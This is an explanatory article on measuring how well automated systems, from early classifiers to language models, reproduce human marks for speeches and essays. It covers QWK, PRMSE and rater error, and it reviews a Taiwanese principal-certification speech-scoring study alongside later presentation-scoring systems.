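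QWK also depends on how the marks are distributed. With only two possible scores, it is the same as ordinary kappa. In an example from Yannakoudakis and Cummins, a system and the human markers agree on 80 of 100 pass-or-fail decisions. Kappa is 0.60 if the humans pass 50 essays, but 0.49 if they pass 80. In another example, a system that agrees with the humans on 65% of essays has a kappa of 0, while one that agrees on 40% has 0.12. Yannakoudakis and Cummins consider this a defect. But the kappa of 0 can be defended, because that system passes three quarters of the good essays and three quarters of the bad ones, so its decisions contain no information about quality.

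### The 2012 thresholds

Large testing programmes still draw heavily on the guidelines in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). They are intended for high-stakes tests in which automated scores complement human ones, so a presentation exam without human markers goes beyond that use. In the usual version of the guidelines, QWK or the correlation between model and human scores should be at least 0.70, and the SMD should be below 0.15. "Degradation", the agreement between two humans minus the agreement between model and human, should be below 0.10.

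The argument for a threshold of 0.70 is that a model with this correlation accounts for about half of the variation in marks (0.70² = 0.49). But half is an arbitrary amount, and the remaining variation includes the raters' random error as well as the model's errors. In Ishikawa's archive of short speeches, even a perfect model would correlate at only about 0.61 with the marks of a typical single rater, so it would miss the threshold.

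Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, measured how the consistency of human raters affects a scoring system's agreement with them. They simulated 10,000 responses with known true scores, along with 200 raters in four groups. Scores from two raters correlated at 0.40 on average in the least consistent group and 0.80 in the most consistent. They compared one good scoring system with the average of two raters from each group. The system's scores were the same in every comparison, but their correlation with the raters' average was 0.69 for the least consistent group and 0.86 for the most consistent. A study that required a correlation of at least 0.70 would therefore reject this system if it used the least consistent raters, even though the system would pass easily with the most consistent ones.

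Degradation overcorrects for such differences. For that same system it ranged from −0.05 to −0.30, where a negative value means that the system agreed with the raters better than they agreed with each other. The lowest values came from the worst raters, so a developer can meet the criterion more easily by using inconsistent raters. When Loukina and colleagues tested different systems against different pairs of raters, some nearly perfect systems ranked below mediocre ones on degradation.

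The 0.70 threshold can also be too lenient. The worst systems in the simulation correlated at 0.71 with the true scores, yet their squared errors were about as large as if they had given every response the average score. Their random errors had spread the scores much too widely, which a correlation does not measure.

### How PRMSE corrects for rater error

PRMSE measures the model against the true scores. This is possible because developers can estimate the size of the raters' error even though they can't observe the individual errors. With an expert's mark again written as $Y = T + e$, the true score plus random error, the difference between model and expert is:

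$$P - Y = (P - T) - e$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over many speakers gives:

$$\text{MSE}(P, Y) = \text{MSE}(P, T) + \sigma_e^2$$

The cross term disappears because the rater's random error is unrelated to the model's error. (This fails if the model has trained on the very marks used for the test, since it may then have learned the errors too.) The variance of the marks splits in the same way, into $\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2$. Subtracting the error variance from both gives:

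$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(P, T)}{\sigma_T^2} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(P, Y) - \sigma_e^2}{\sigma_Y^2 - \sigma_e^2}$$

Developers can estimate $\sigma_e^2$ only if at least some of the talks have two independent marks. If the two raters are equally strict, the difference between their marks contains two random errors, so half the average squared difference estimates the variance of one error.

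Suppose the marks have a variance of 100 and the squared differences between two raters average 80. The error variance is half of that, 40, which leaves a true-score variance of 60. If the squared differences between the model and one rater average 55, the model's error against the true scores is 55 − 40 = 15, and PRMSE is 1 − 15/60 = 0.75. Without the correction for rater error, the result would be 1 − 55/100 = 0.45. If the model's scores have the best possible average and spread, they correlate with a single rater's at 0.67, so the model would miss the 2012 threshold even though it accounts for three quarters of the variance in true scores.

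Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, an ETS study, split PRMSE into three parts. With slightly simpler notation:

$$\text{PRMSE} = \rho^2 - \left(\rho - \frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_T}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\mu_P - \mu_T}{\sigma_T}\right)^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's scores and the true scores. The second term penalizes scores with the wrong spread, and the third penalizes scores with the wrong average. Developers can remove both penalties by rescaling the scores after training, but $\rho$ depends on the information the model extracts from the recording. The highest possible PRMSE is therefore $\rho^2$. A PRMSE of 0.70 requires a correlation with true scores of at least 0.84, so it is a much stricter requirement than a correlation of 0.70.

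An example in the ETS guide shows what the correction does in practice. In a school test with five short written tasks, the results were:

| Task | QWK, two raters | QWK, model and rater | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The model looks poor on the first four tasks if judged by QWK alone, but PRMSE shows that the reasons differ. On task 1 the raters were consistent and the model performed badly, whereas on tasks 2 and 3 much of the disagreement came from the raters. Still, only task 5 reached the minimum $\rho^2$ of 0.80 that ETS wanted for this low-stakes test.

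The correction gives a fairer evaluation of the model, but doesn't make unreliable marks good enough for training. In ETS's experience, when the QWK between raters is below 0.60, models trained on their marks are nearly always too inaccurate to use. This is a serious obstacle for presentations, since many of the rater studies found agreement around or below that level. More training data can compensate for some random error, but not for a bias that the raters share. Even a PRMSE of 1 wouldn't rule out such a bias.

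Casabianca and colleagues also found an item with a QWK of 0.86, an SMD of 0.01 and a PRMSE of only 0.25. The model met the usual thresholds for use on this item, but by PRMSE it was a poor predictor. They don't explain the conflict. Rater error can't explain it, because by the formulas above a QWK of 0.86 implies a PRMSE of at least 0.43 if both describe the same scores and responses. One possible reason is that QWK was calculated from rounded scores and PRMSE from unrounded ones. If a model gave every good answer 0.51 and every bad one 0.49, its scores would be perfect after rounding but almost constant before it. The two figures may also come from different samples, since rater error can be estimated only from responses with two marks. ETS recommends testing the accuracy of scores in the form that will count towards the result.

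### One test item, made worse in steps

A higher PRMSE is better, but an examining body also needs to know how high it must be. To find out, Casabianca and colleagues deliberately degraded good scores and examined how this affected the test results.

The researchers used an English test for schoolchildren with 26 multiple-choice reading questions and six written tasks, taken by 11,532 children. In one written task, the children described a picture for 0, 1 or 2 points. The model scored this task very accurately, with a PRMSE of 0.986. The researchers then made its scores less accurate by adding random noise (which reduces the correlation with the true scores), shifting the average or changing the spread. They used human marks for the other written tasks. For each version, they recalculated every child's overall score and placement in one of four proficiency levels, and compared the results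 with those from human marks alone.

They also repeated the analysis on shorter tests. The picture task supplied 4.7% of the available points in the full test, 5.6% when they removed three of the written tasks, and 8.7% when they also removed half of the reading questions. These are the main results for the longest and shortest tests:

| Scores on the picture task | PRMSE | QWK | Typical change in test score, full / shortest | Children at the same level, full / shortest |
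|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.986 | 0.90 | 2.5 / 7.9 | 99.3% / 98.8% |
| Correlation cut by 5% | 0.882 | 0.84 | 2.7 / 8.1 | 99.2% / 98.6% |
| Cut by 10% | 0.788 | 0.79 | 5.4 / 11.9 | 98.5% / 97.6% |
| Cut by 15% | 0.701 | 0.74 | 7.0 / 14.2 | 98.2% / 96.7% |
| Cut by 20% | 0.603 | 0.67 | 7.4 / 16.1 | 97.5% / 95.8% |
| Cut by 25% | 0.528 | 0.62 | 7.1 / 15.2 | 97.3% / 90.5% |
| Cut by 30% | 0.464 | 0.57 | 6.7 / 16.7 | 96.8% / 90.0% |
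| Average moved by over half a standard deviation | 0.661 | 0.78 | 2.9 / 8.0 | 99.1% / 92.2% |
| Spread made too wide | 0.678 | 0.85 | 2.6 / 8.2 | 99.3% / 98.7% |

The typical change is the root-mean-square difference, in points on the test's own scale. The standard deviation of scores was about 60 for the full test and up to 72 for the shortest. In the worst case, a single task worth less than 9% of the points produced a typical change of 16.7 points, more than a fifth of a standard deviation, and one child in ten received a different level.

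Noise in the model's scores did the most harm to the test scores. Moving the average had little effect on most of them because the researchers re-estimated the difficulty of each task for every version of the scores. When the model scored a task higher, the task's estimated difficulty fell, which largely cancelled the effect. Many presentation exams have no such correction. If an exam compares one raw score with a fixed pass mark, a model that scores half a standard deviation higher raises the result by that full amount.

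Casabianca and colleagues suggest a minimum PRMSE of 0.70 unless other evidence supports the scores, noting that automated scores below this value had a notable impact on test results. But the table doesn't show a sharp break at 0.70. On the full test, the typical change had already doubled at 0.788, while widening the spread took PRMSE below 0.70 and did almost no harm. A better argument for 0.70 is that it holds a model to the same standard as a single human rater. Testing organisations often require a reliability of at least 0.70 from human raters, and that reliability equals the squared correlation between one rater's marks and the true scores. The comparison still favours the model, because according to the guide a human's errors should be unrelated to anything else about the speaker, and this may not be true of a program's errors.

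For this reason the study sets a second level, at roughly 0.95. Below it, the model's errors could include construct-irrelevant variance that the human marks don't contain. For example, a model might score perfectly except that it takes a full standard deviation off one speaker in five because of a feature of their voice that the experts ignore. Its mean squared error would be one fifth of the true-score variance, so its PRMSE would be 0.80, well above the minimum. A model with a PRMSE of 0.95 could still do this to one speaker in twenty, so groups need separate checks even when the figure for all speakers together is very high.

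The ETS guide leaves the choice of a threshold between 0.70 and 0.95 to judgement. The choice depends on how much the case for the scores relies on agreement with humans, how the scores count towards the final result, and how much harm they could do. The guide also recommends that everyone involved agree on the threshold before the evaluation, so that nobody can choose one because the model meets it.

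### A single speech is a very short test

In the simulation, the same damaged scores had a larger effect when the test was shorter. A presentation exam with one speech is the extreme case, because the speech supplies all the points and no reading questions reduce the effect of a scoring error. By the guide's criteria, a high-stakes exam that a model marks alone should have a PRMSE near 0.95.

If the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks, a model with a PRMSE of 0.70 has a typical error of √0.30 × 10 = 5.5 marks. At a PRMSE of 0.95, the typical error is 2.2 marks. An error of 5.5 marks could easily decide whether a speaker near the pass mark passes.

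Marking one speech on nine criteria gives less independent evidence than marking nine test items, because a bad microphone or a faulty transcript can affect several criteria at once. Errors with a common cause don't cancel out when the marks are added up. Several speeches on different occasions would help more, as would a human marker. ETS considered 0.75 defensible for a high-stakes writing test with only two tasks, but it averaged the program's score with a human's for each task and had years of experience with a similar model.

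### Designs that inflate agreement

These thresholds apply only if the study measured agreement properly. Agreement will look too high if the same speaker appears in both the training and the test data. Suen and Hung avoided this by dividing their short clips by speaker instead of at random. The same problem arises when a candidate retakes an exam or gives several talks, so all recordings of one person must go in the same set.

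Developers can also leak information by using the test results to improve the model. ETS advises comparing versions on the training data and using the evaluation sample only for the final choice. This matters just as much for prompted language models, whose developers may think they haven't trained anything. If someone tried 20 unrelated, useless prompts on 30 speakers, chance alone would give the best prompt a correlation of about 0.35 with the experts, and a report that mentioned only that prompt would make it look modestly successful.

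Selective reporting is common enough to distort the literature. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97. Some studies reported an average across prompts or models, some a range, and some only the best result. Li and colleagues judged the figures too inconsistent to combine.

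The mix of speakers can raise agreement too. When most marks bunch in the middle, exact agreement is high for almost any model. If 80% of speakers deserve a 3, a program that gives everyone a 3 is right 80% of the time, though its QWK is zero. Correlations and the ICC instead rise when the speakers differ more. Suppose a model's errors have a variance of 50. If the speakers' true scores also have a variance of 50, the model's scores correlate with them at 0.71. If the researchers recruit beginners and professionals and the variance of true scores rises to 200, the correlation rises to 0.89, even though the errors are the same size.

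PRMSE depends partly on how spread out the scores are, and a study of schoolwork suggests that this effect can be strong. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models score answers from a Massachusetts state test. Claude Sonnet 4 gave exactly the official score to 54% of the maths answers and 51% of the reading comprehension answers, and was off by half a point on average in both subjects. Its PRMSE, however, was 0.73 in maths and 0.94 in reading, probably in large part because the reading scores were more spread out. A test sample should therefore resemble the people who will take the exam. Researchers who deliberately add rare high and low performers need to correct for this in the analysis.

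Missing results are harder to notice. Tian and colleagues had 262 science answers, but their figures cover 255 for one model and only 158 for another. If the missing answers were the difficult ones, agreement on the rest overstates agreement on the full set. In a presentation study, recordings with poor sound or failed transcripts are the most likely to drop out, but an exam still has to give those candidates a result.

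Small samples produce more results that are high by luck, although they don't raise agreement on average. Readers can't recognise a lucky result if the study reports no confidence interval. If a model's scores correlate at 0.80 with the experts' marks, the 95% confidence interval is 0.53 to 0.92 with 18 test speakers, the number in Suen and Hung's final test, and 0.72 to 0.86 with 100. PRMSE is even more uncertain because rater error must also be estimated. In the ETS simulation, only 568 of the 11,532 test takers had two human scores for that estimate. With 18 speakers and two raters, a study could hardly distinguish a PRMSE of 0.70 from one of 0.95.

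## How well did a model reproduce the marks in a real certification exam?

Taiwan's National Academy for Educational Research trains people who have passed the selection exam for school principals, and their assessment includes a three-minute impromptu speech. In *Toward Automating Oral Presentation Scoring During Principal Certification Program* (online 2017, print 2019), Hsiao and colleagues trained a model to predict the marks for these speeches. This study comes closer than any other to a real test of automated presentation scoring, because the speakers were candidates in a certification programme.

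Ming-Chuan Hsieh, a co-author who works at the academy, describes the exam in a separate analysis, *Who is a Good Speaker?* (Hsieh, 2017). Candidates speak three times during their training. Experienced principals comment on the first two speeches, and the third counts for 5% of the final grade. Each candidate draws a topic from a bag and has a few minutes to prepare. Topics include a graduation address and the opening of a school anniversary.

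At a weight of 5%, ten extra marks for the speech add only half a mark to the final grade, so the speech alone will rarely decide the outcome. But some counties use the grades to assign new principals to schools, and according to Hsieh, most candidates try hard to score well as a result.

### The speeches and their marks

The score sheet has seven items under four headings:

| Heading | What the raters judge |
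|---|---|
| Content | Keeps to the topic; clear and orderly structure; wording that suits the audience |
| Manner | Appropriate bearing |
| Delivery | Standard pronunciation; suitable intonation and volume, with fluent sentences |
| Timing | Keeps to the time without a rushed ending |

About 200 candidates spoke in 2014, and Hsiao and colleagues used the 128 whom at least three coaching principals had marked. Hsieh also analysed 128 speeches, very probably the same ones, but reports that two senior principals marked each speech from an anonymised recording. Hsieh adds that speeches were excluded if the recording was unclear or if the candidate had spoken Hokkien, which is widely used in Taiwan, instead of Mandarin. The two papers may use different sets of marks for the same recordings. In either case, more than a third of the candidates were left out of the evaluation.

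The coaching principals did not agree very well. Cronbach's alpha for their combined marks was 0.58 for the total score. It rose to 0.63 after rank normalisation, which replaces each rater's marks with that rater's ranking of the speakers. This removes differences in strictness, but also information about how good the speakers were as a group.

Hsieh's analysis suggests how large the differences in strictness were. Eight principals marked each item on three levels, depending on whether the speech met the description slightly, partly or fully. Hsieh then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that estimates ability and strictness together:

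$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

$P_k$ is the probability that a speaker gets level $k$, and $P_{k-1}$ is the probability of the level below. $\theta$ is the speaker's ability, $\delta$ the item's difficulty, $\alpha$ the rater's strictness, and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of reaching level $k$. Estimates of $\alpha$ ranged from −5.75 for the most lenient rater to −1.18 for the strictest. For the same performance, the most lenient rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring levels were therefore about 97 times the strictest rater's ($e^{4.57}$). Even without the most lenient rater, the largest ratio was about 11.

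Adjusting for the raters' strictness changed the ranking a good deal. One candidate rose from 45th place to 9th, and two who had shared first place fell to fifth. The adjusted ranks may be wrong, though, because the academy had divided the speakers into four groups, each with its own pair of raters. A group's low marks could reflect strict raters or weak speakers, and only speeches marked by raters from more than one group can show which. The eight raters, all principals, had practised on the same five speeches, but Hsieh doesn't mention using these to link the groups.

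Practice had not settled every disagreement about what the items meant either. Some principals thought "standard" pronunciation meant speaking like a newsreader, while others felt that a Taiwanese accent made a speech more approachable. They agreed to accept any pronunciation that listeners could understand. A model trained on the marks can learn this rule only from how the raters applied it.

### Turning a speech into a score

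Hsiao and colleagues measured the sound and movement in many short units of each recording. Speeches contain different numbers of units, but a standard classifier needs the same number of inputs for each speech, so the researchers used two methods to summarise the units in a profile of fixed length.

In the "bag-of-words" method, a program groups similar units of sound or movement from all the recordings into types, then counts how often each type occurs in a given speech. The "words" are these types, not the words the candidate spoke. With only three types of sound, a speech's profile might be 50% level voice, 20% rising voice and 30% silence.

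Fisher-vector encoding keeps more detail because it also records how the units in a speech differ from the typical unit of each type. If two candidates raise their voices equally often but one raises theirs much further, this method can show the difference.

Neither summary keeps the order of the units. Swapping the two halves of a recording would hardly change its profile, even though the speech might no longer make sense.

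Hsiao and colleagues then trained a classifier only to tell the best speeches from the worst, whereas most models that predict marks learn from every speech in the training data. The academy's record of the project, *自動化口語評分系統之研究* ("A study of an automated oral scoring system", 2015), gives the cut-offs as the top and bottom 20%, which is only about 26 of the 128 speeches at each end.

Leaving out the speeches with middling marks makes sense when the marks contain so much error. If reliability is 0.58 and both the true scores and the errors are normally distributed, about 93% of the speeches marked in the top fifth are truly better than average, compared with little more than half of those marked just above the middle. The classifier learns from fewer examples, but a much smaller share of them have the wrong label.

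The classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two groups with the widest possible gap. In its simplest form, it scores a speech by its distance from that boundary:

$$d = \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the profile of the speech, $w$ contains the classifier's learned weight for each number in the profile, and $b$ is a constant. A speech far on the good side gets a high positive score, one far on the bad side gets a strongly negative score, and one near the boundary gets a score around zero. These scores can rank all the speeches even though the classifier has only two classes, "good" and "bad".

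An examining body would need a further step to convert the distances into marks, because a distance of 0.8 does not mean 80 out of 100 and nothing in the method ties any distance to the pass standard. It would also have to check that the conversion still worked for the next group of candidates.

### How close the scores came

The model's scores had a rank-order correlation of 0.62 with the experts' original total marks and 0.66 with the rank-normalised totals. With 128 speeches, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation is about 0.50 to 0.72.

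Hsiao and colleagues predicted the total mark and marks on four narrower dimensions, each in its original and rank-normalised form, making ten in all. They compared their method with support vector regression, a related technique that learns directly from the marks of all the training speeches. Their method's correlations were higher by an average of 0.049, or 9.8%, which implies averages of about 0.50 for regression and 0.55 for their method. The gain is plausible, given the noise in the marks, but small compared with the uncertainty in any single correlation.

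An average correlation of 0.55 means that the model predicted some dimensions much less well than the total. One of the better results was 0.61, for a combined mark for content, structure and wording. Without that figure and the two for the total, the other seven correlations average only about 0.51. This is surprising for a system that measures sound and movement, since most of those seven concern something other than content.

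The correlation for the total looks better after allowing for rater error. With an alpha of 0.58, even a perfect model would correlate with the original marks at only √0.58 = 0.76, or 0.79 for the rank-normalised marks. If alpha describes the average of three raters, a single rater's reliability is about 0.32, and a model with as much error as one rater would reach a correlation of only about 0.43. Hsiao and colleagues' model was therefore probably more accurate than a typical coaching principal working alone.

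Hsiao and colleagues reported no PRMSE, the share of variation in true scores that a model accounts for, but the published figures allow an estimate of the highest value the model could have reached:

$$\text{PRMSE}_{\max} = \frac{r^2}{\text{reliability}}: \qquad \frac{0.62^2}{0.58} = 0.66 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.66^2}{0.63} = 0.69$$

Both values are just below the minimum of 0.70 that ETS researchers suggest, and far below the roughly 0.95 that a model would need to mark a high-stakes speech alone. It would take the average of about four coaching principals' marks to track the true scores equally well.

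This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The distances have been converted into marks with the best possible average and spread.
- A rank-order correlation is close to the ordinary correlation that the formula requires.
- Alpha is a good estimate of the reliability of the marks used in the test.
- The raters' errors are independent of one another and of the model's errors.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, since the coaching principals may well share tastes that the model has learned. The estimate is also imprecise. Even if alpha were exactly 0.58, the confidence interval for the correlation would allow a PRMSE between 0.43 and 0.88, so the study can't show whether the model meets the 0.70 minimum.

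Room differences could also have inflated the correlation if strict and lenient raters had marked groups filmed in different rooms, because a model could then have gained accuracy by recognising the room. Rank normalisation partly checks for this by removing each rater's strictness. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.66 after normalisation, so the model is unlikely to have relied mainly on such a cue.

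### Ten speeches marked twice

Hsiao and colleagues describe their system as reliable and consistent compared with human experts. To test this, they asked two experts to mark ten of the speeches a second time. For the rank-normalised total, the experts' marks from the two occasions correlated at 0.53. The model's correlations with the experts were 0.65 and 0.61.

Ten speeches are too few to support the comparison. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.65 runs from about 0.03 to 0.91, and for 0.53 it runs from about −0.15 to 0.87. The formula for the rank-order correlation shows how easily the result could change:

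$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum D^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

$D$ is the difference between a speaker's two ranks and $n$ is the number of speakers. If two rankings of ten speakers are identical except that the fourth and seventh are swapped, those two speakers' ranks each differ by three. The squared differences then sum to 9 + 9 = 18, and the correlation falls from 1 to 0.89, a drop nearly as large as the gap between 0.65 and 0.53.

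The comparison would favour the model even with a thousand speeches, because rater error affects both of the experts' markings. If 0.53 were the experts' exact reliability, a perfect model would correlate with one of their markings at √0.53 = 0.73. A correlation of 0.65 would then mean that the model had less error than a single expert marking, but was still below the maximum of 0.73.

In a later article, *A Preliminary Study for Automatic Scoring System in Oral Presentation* (2018), Hsieh, Tsai and Lee again concluded that a machine can agree with human raters more closely than the raters agree with each other. This is believable, but it is a low standard because these raters were so inconsistent.

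They also concluded that machine learning works well as long as the collected speeches vary enough in quality. But more variation also raises the measured correlation. Assuming the same normal distribution as before, a model that correlates at 0.62 with the marks of all speakers would reach about 0.76 if researchers tested it only on the top and bottom fifths. Most exam candidates fall between those groups, and in Hsieh's data the great majority had average marks between 2 and 3 on the three-level scale.

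### Marks for content without any words

The correlation of 0.61 for content, structure and wording is the most surprising result in the study. The model had no transcript, so it could not check whether a candidate had kept to the topic. The profiles also discard the order of events, so the model could not track how the speech developed.

Strong correlations among the seven items explain part of this. Suppose the content mark correlated at 0.9 with the total. A model that did not measure content, but whose predictions correlated at 0.62 with the total, could correlate with the content mark at about 0.62 × 0.9 = 0.56. The items may correlate because candidates who prepare good material also speak more fluently, or because the principals let a general impression influence every item.

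The principals wrote comments on each speaker, and Hsieh's paper collects those on the strongest and weakest third, which give some direct evidence of what the principals noticed. Under "content", the weak speakers' faults included nervousness with constant pauses, too many filler words, and frequent glances down at notes. Under "structure", the fault was that the pauses were too indistinct for listeners to take everything in. A microphone and a camera can pick up all of these faults. The model may therefore have predicted the content marks well because those marks partly measured delivery.

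The principals also praised strong speakers for short stories, humour, a clear sequence of points and a closing summary. A model based on sound and movement could hardly give high marks for these reasons. One weak speaker promised five points and delivered three. An attentive listener would notice this, but it might not show in the speaker's voice or gestures.

Researchers could test whether the model was following delivery by asking some principals to mark only the transcripts for content and structure, then comparing the model's scores with those marks. A correlation far below 0.61 would mean that it was. Adding a transcript to the system would also be useful, and the academy's project record lists this among the improvements the system still needs.

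### What remains untested

All the published results come from one year's candidates and treat them as a single group. They don't show whether the model would work in another year, with different topics, cameras and raters, or whether it is equally accurate for men and women or for people with different accents. If the speeches of candidates who speak Hokkien were left out, as Hsieh reports, there is no evidence of how well the model works for them.

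The choice of a 20% cut-off at each end could also have raised the correlations. If the researchers chose 20% over, say, 10% or 30% by comparing results on all 128 speeches, information from the test leaked into the model. The academy's record reports that training on the extremes gave closer agreement than training on all the data, but it doesn't explain how the researchers arrived at 20%. Only a new group of candidates, scored with every setting fixed in advance, could show how much of the agreement would remain.

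The model's best result for the total mark, 0.66, is also based on rank-normalised marks, so it reflects only how candidates rank within the group. That might be enough for a county that assigns schools by rank, but not for a certificate with a fixed standard.

### Did the academy ever use it?

There is no sign that the system was ever used to mark real candidates. The academy's record lists the project as completed in 2015 and describes the results as preliminary work for future assessments, such as those used to certify or recruit teachers. It recommends using more speeches and more raters, and finding better ways to deal with noise in the recordings. Sun and Lee's *A Multimodal Active Learning Approach toward Identifying Samples to Label* (2016) examined how to choose which speeches human raters should mark to train such a system, so development was continuing.

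Later descriptions of the academy's assessments mention only human markers for spoken tasks. In *校長也要素養* ("Principals need competencies too"), Hsieh describes an exercise in which candidates film themselves making a 90-second statement to the press about a school scandal. Two senior academics or principals mark each assignment, a testing specialist checks their reliability, and the markers meet to resolve large differences.

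The academy has since become interested in language models, though for written work. Hsieh's *生成式人工智慧在領導評量之應用* ("Applying generative AI to leadership assessment"), which draws on a 2025 project report, describes a trial in which ChatGPT marked school improvement plans by 131 candidates. Mentors and outside experts had marked the same plans, as usual. Hsieh recommends that the AI draft feedback for a mentor to revise, partly because mentors feared that candidates would recognise the formulaic comments and trust them less.

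## How accurate are other models, from early systems to language models?

Other models of presentation skill have had correlations with human marks from 0.14 to 0.91. The Taiwanese model's correlations of 0.62 to 0.66 are near the middle of that range. The studies differ too much in their speakers, raters and tests for these figures to show which method is best.

Educational Testing Service (ETS) built some of the first models in the mid-2010s, from 56 presentations by 14 speakers, who were probably among the 17 people whom Joe and colleagues recorded on four tasks each. Experts agreed at only 0.39 on the overall mark, and the models correlated with it at about 0.44. If 0.39 is the reliability of one expert, that expert's marks correlate with the true scores at √0.39 = 0.62. After correcting for error in the experts' marks, the models' correlation with the true scores was 0.59 if the overall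 mark came from two experts, or 0.70 if it came from one. The models were therefore about as accurate as a single expert. But this estimate is very rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.44 would be 0.20 to 0.63 even if the 56 presentations had come from 56 different people.

At about the same time, Wörtwein and colleagues studied 45 people who practised in front of a virtual audience. According to Sümer and colleagues, who reviewed the early work, raters compared two videos side by side on aspects such as eye contact and flow of speech. This is a sensible way to test whether practice helped, but a model trained on such comparisons learns only to rank talks.

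Several later systems also measure delivery. *AI-Assisted Enhancement of Student Presentation Skills* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2022) tried ready-made web services for pronunciation and facial expression. *PIAS* (Hosseini-Kivanani, Taghva and Niebuhr, 2026) used a fixed formula for voice and gesture. *Audio-Visual Evaluation of Oratory Skills* (Michelson and Peleg, 2021) trained a neural network on TED talks, with view counts in place of marks. Other papers have used language models, including *The Art of Audience Engagement* (Schmälzle, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which studied science talks, and *PolyPresentation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which built a practice platform.

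| Study | Talks compared with human judgements | Source of the judgements | What the model received | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sümer and colleagues, first round | 160 | 4 trained raters | Voice, face, body | New speakers | r = 0.61 |
| The same, second round | 91 | 4 trained raters | Voice, face, body | Same speakers, new task | r = 0.41 |
| Suen and Hung | About 18 of 120 | 3 experts per talk | Voice, face, eyes, transcript | New speakers | ρ = 0.69 to 0.78 |
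| Chen, Lai and colleagues | 36 | 1 teacher | Voice | Ready-made tool | r = 0.14 (fluency), 0.45 (pronunciation) |
| Hosseini-Kivanani and colleagues | 33, by 11 speakers | 20 instructors | Voice, hand-counted gestures | Fixed formula | ρ = 0.84 |
| Harsh and colleagues | 20 | Expert raters | Transcript, descriptions of voice and movement | Prompted models | Mean kappa 0.41 |
| Schmälzle and colleagues | 24 | 30 lay readers per talk | Transcript | Prompted models | r = 0.69 |
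| Chen, Li and colleagues | 20 | Number of raters not given | Transcript, slides, timing, answers to questions | Platform using GPT-5 | QWK 0.49 to 0.90 |
| Michelson and Peleg | 2,401, less the middle third | View counts | Voice, face, body | Five-fold cross-validation | AUC 0.65 |

In the table, r is the Pearson correlation and ρ is the rank-order correlation. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen popular talk above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so random scoring would give 0.5.

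### Which criteria do models predict well?

The highest agreement comes from PolyPresentation, which records a rehearsal and then asks the presenter questions about it. Several of its modules use GPT-5. Chen, Li and colleagues compared its marks with human marks for 20 academic conference talks, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Criterion | Pearson r | QWK | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
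| Appropriateness for audience and purpose | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Clarity | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Interaction with the audience | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

They conclude that the platform agrees with people more closely on criteria based on evidence than on subjective ones, but the last column suggests another explanation. The platform's marks for persuasiveness were closer to the human marks than its marks for clarity were, yet QWK was much lower for persuasiveness. This can happen when the talks hardly differ in persuasiveness, because even small errors then change their order. The low QWK may therefore reflect how similar the 20 speakers were rather than an inability to judge persuasion.

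The agreement on analysis is surprisingly high. If all the marks were whole numbers, as the published averages suggest, an average error of 0.20 over 20 talks means a total error of four points, so the platform must have matched the human mark exactly on at least 16 talks. Pairs of experts rarely agree so well on an 11-point scale. Chen, Li and colleagues don't report how many people gave the human marks or how well those people agreed, so the platform's accuracy can't be compared with agreement between human raters. They also don't say whether they adjusted the platform using the same talks.

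The headline QWK of 0.83 was calculated by pooling the marks for all five criteria, whereas the QWKs for the individual criteria average 0.73. Pooling raises the figure because the human marks averaged 7.0 for appropriateness but only 5.5 for interaction. A model that had learned this difference but couldn't tell one speaker from another would still have a pooled QWK above zero.

Harsh and colleagues found much weaker agreement with older models. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini on 12 criteria. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with an average weighted kappa of 0.41. For vocal expression, the kappas were:

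- Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.45
- GPT-4o mini: 0.29
- Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0.11
- o1-mini: 0.09

With 20 speakers, the 95% interval for a kappa of 0.45 runs from about 0 to 0.74 if kappa behaves like a correlation. The interval for 0.29 covers most of the same range, so another 20 speakers could easily change the order of the models.

Harsh and colleagues suggest that some disagreements may be the raters' mistakes. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a 1 to a student who kept both hands still and overlapping throughout, while the human raters gave a 3. The model may well have been right about the hands, but one example picked from the disagreements can't show which side is usually right. To find that out, new raters would have to judge a random sample of disagreements without knowing which mark came from the model.

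Chen, Lai and colleagues show that a model can fail when it measures too few features of speech. Their ready-made tool based its fluency score on silent gaps between words, and its scores correlated at only 0.14 with an experienced teacher's. In the worst case, the two scores differed by 51 points out of 100. The teacher found the speech in that case choppy and unnatural, with poor stress and rhythm, but it contained few long pauses for the tool to detect. Pauses are still useful evidence, since Uehara's model combined them with other measurements and predicted fluency far better, though against a much more reliable benchmark.

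The tool also gave nearly everyone a similar score. Its fluency scores spanned 14 points, compared with 46 for the teacher's. The correlation for pronunciation was higher, at 0.45, but the tool scored 15 of the 36 students more than 20 points higher than the teacher did, enough that they could pass with the tool and fail with the teacher.

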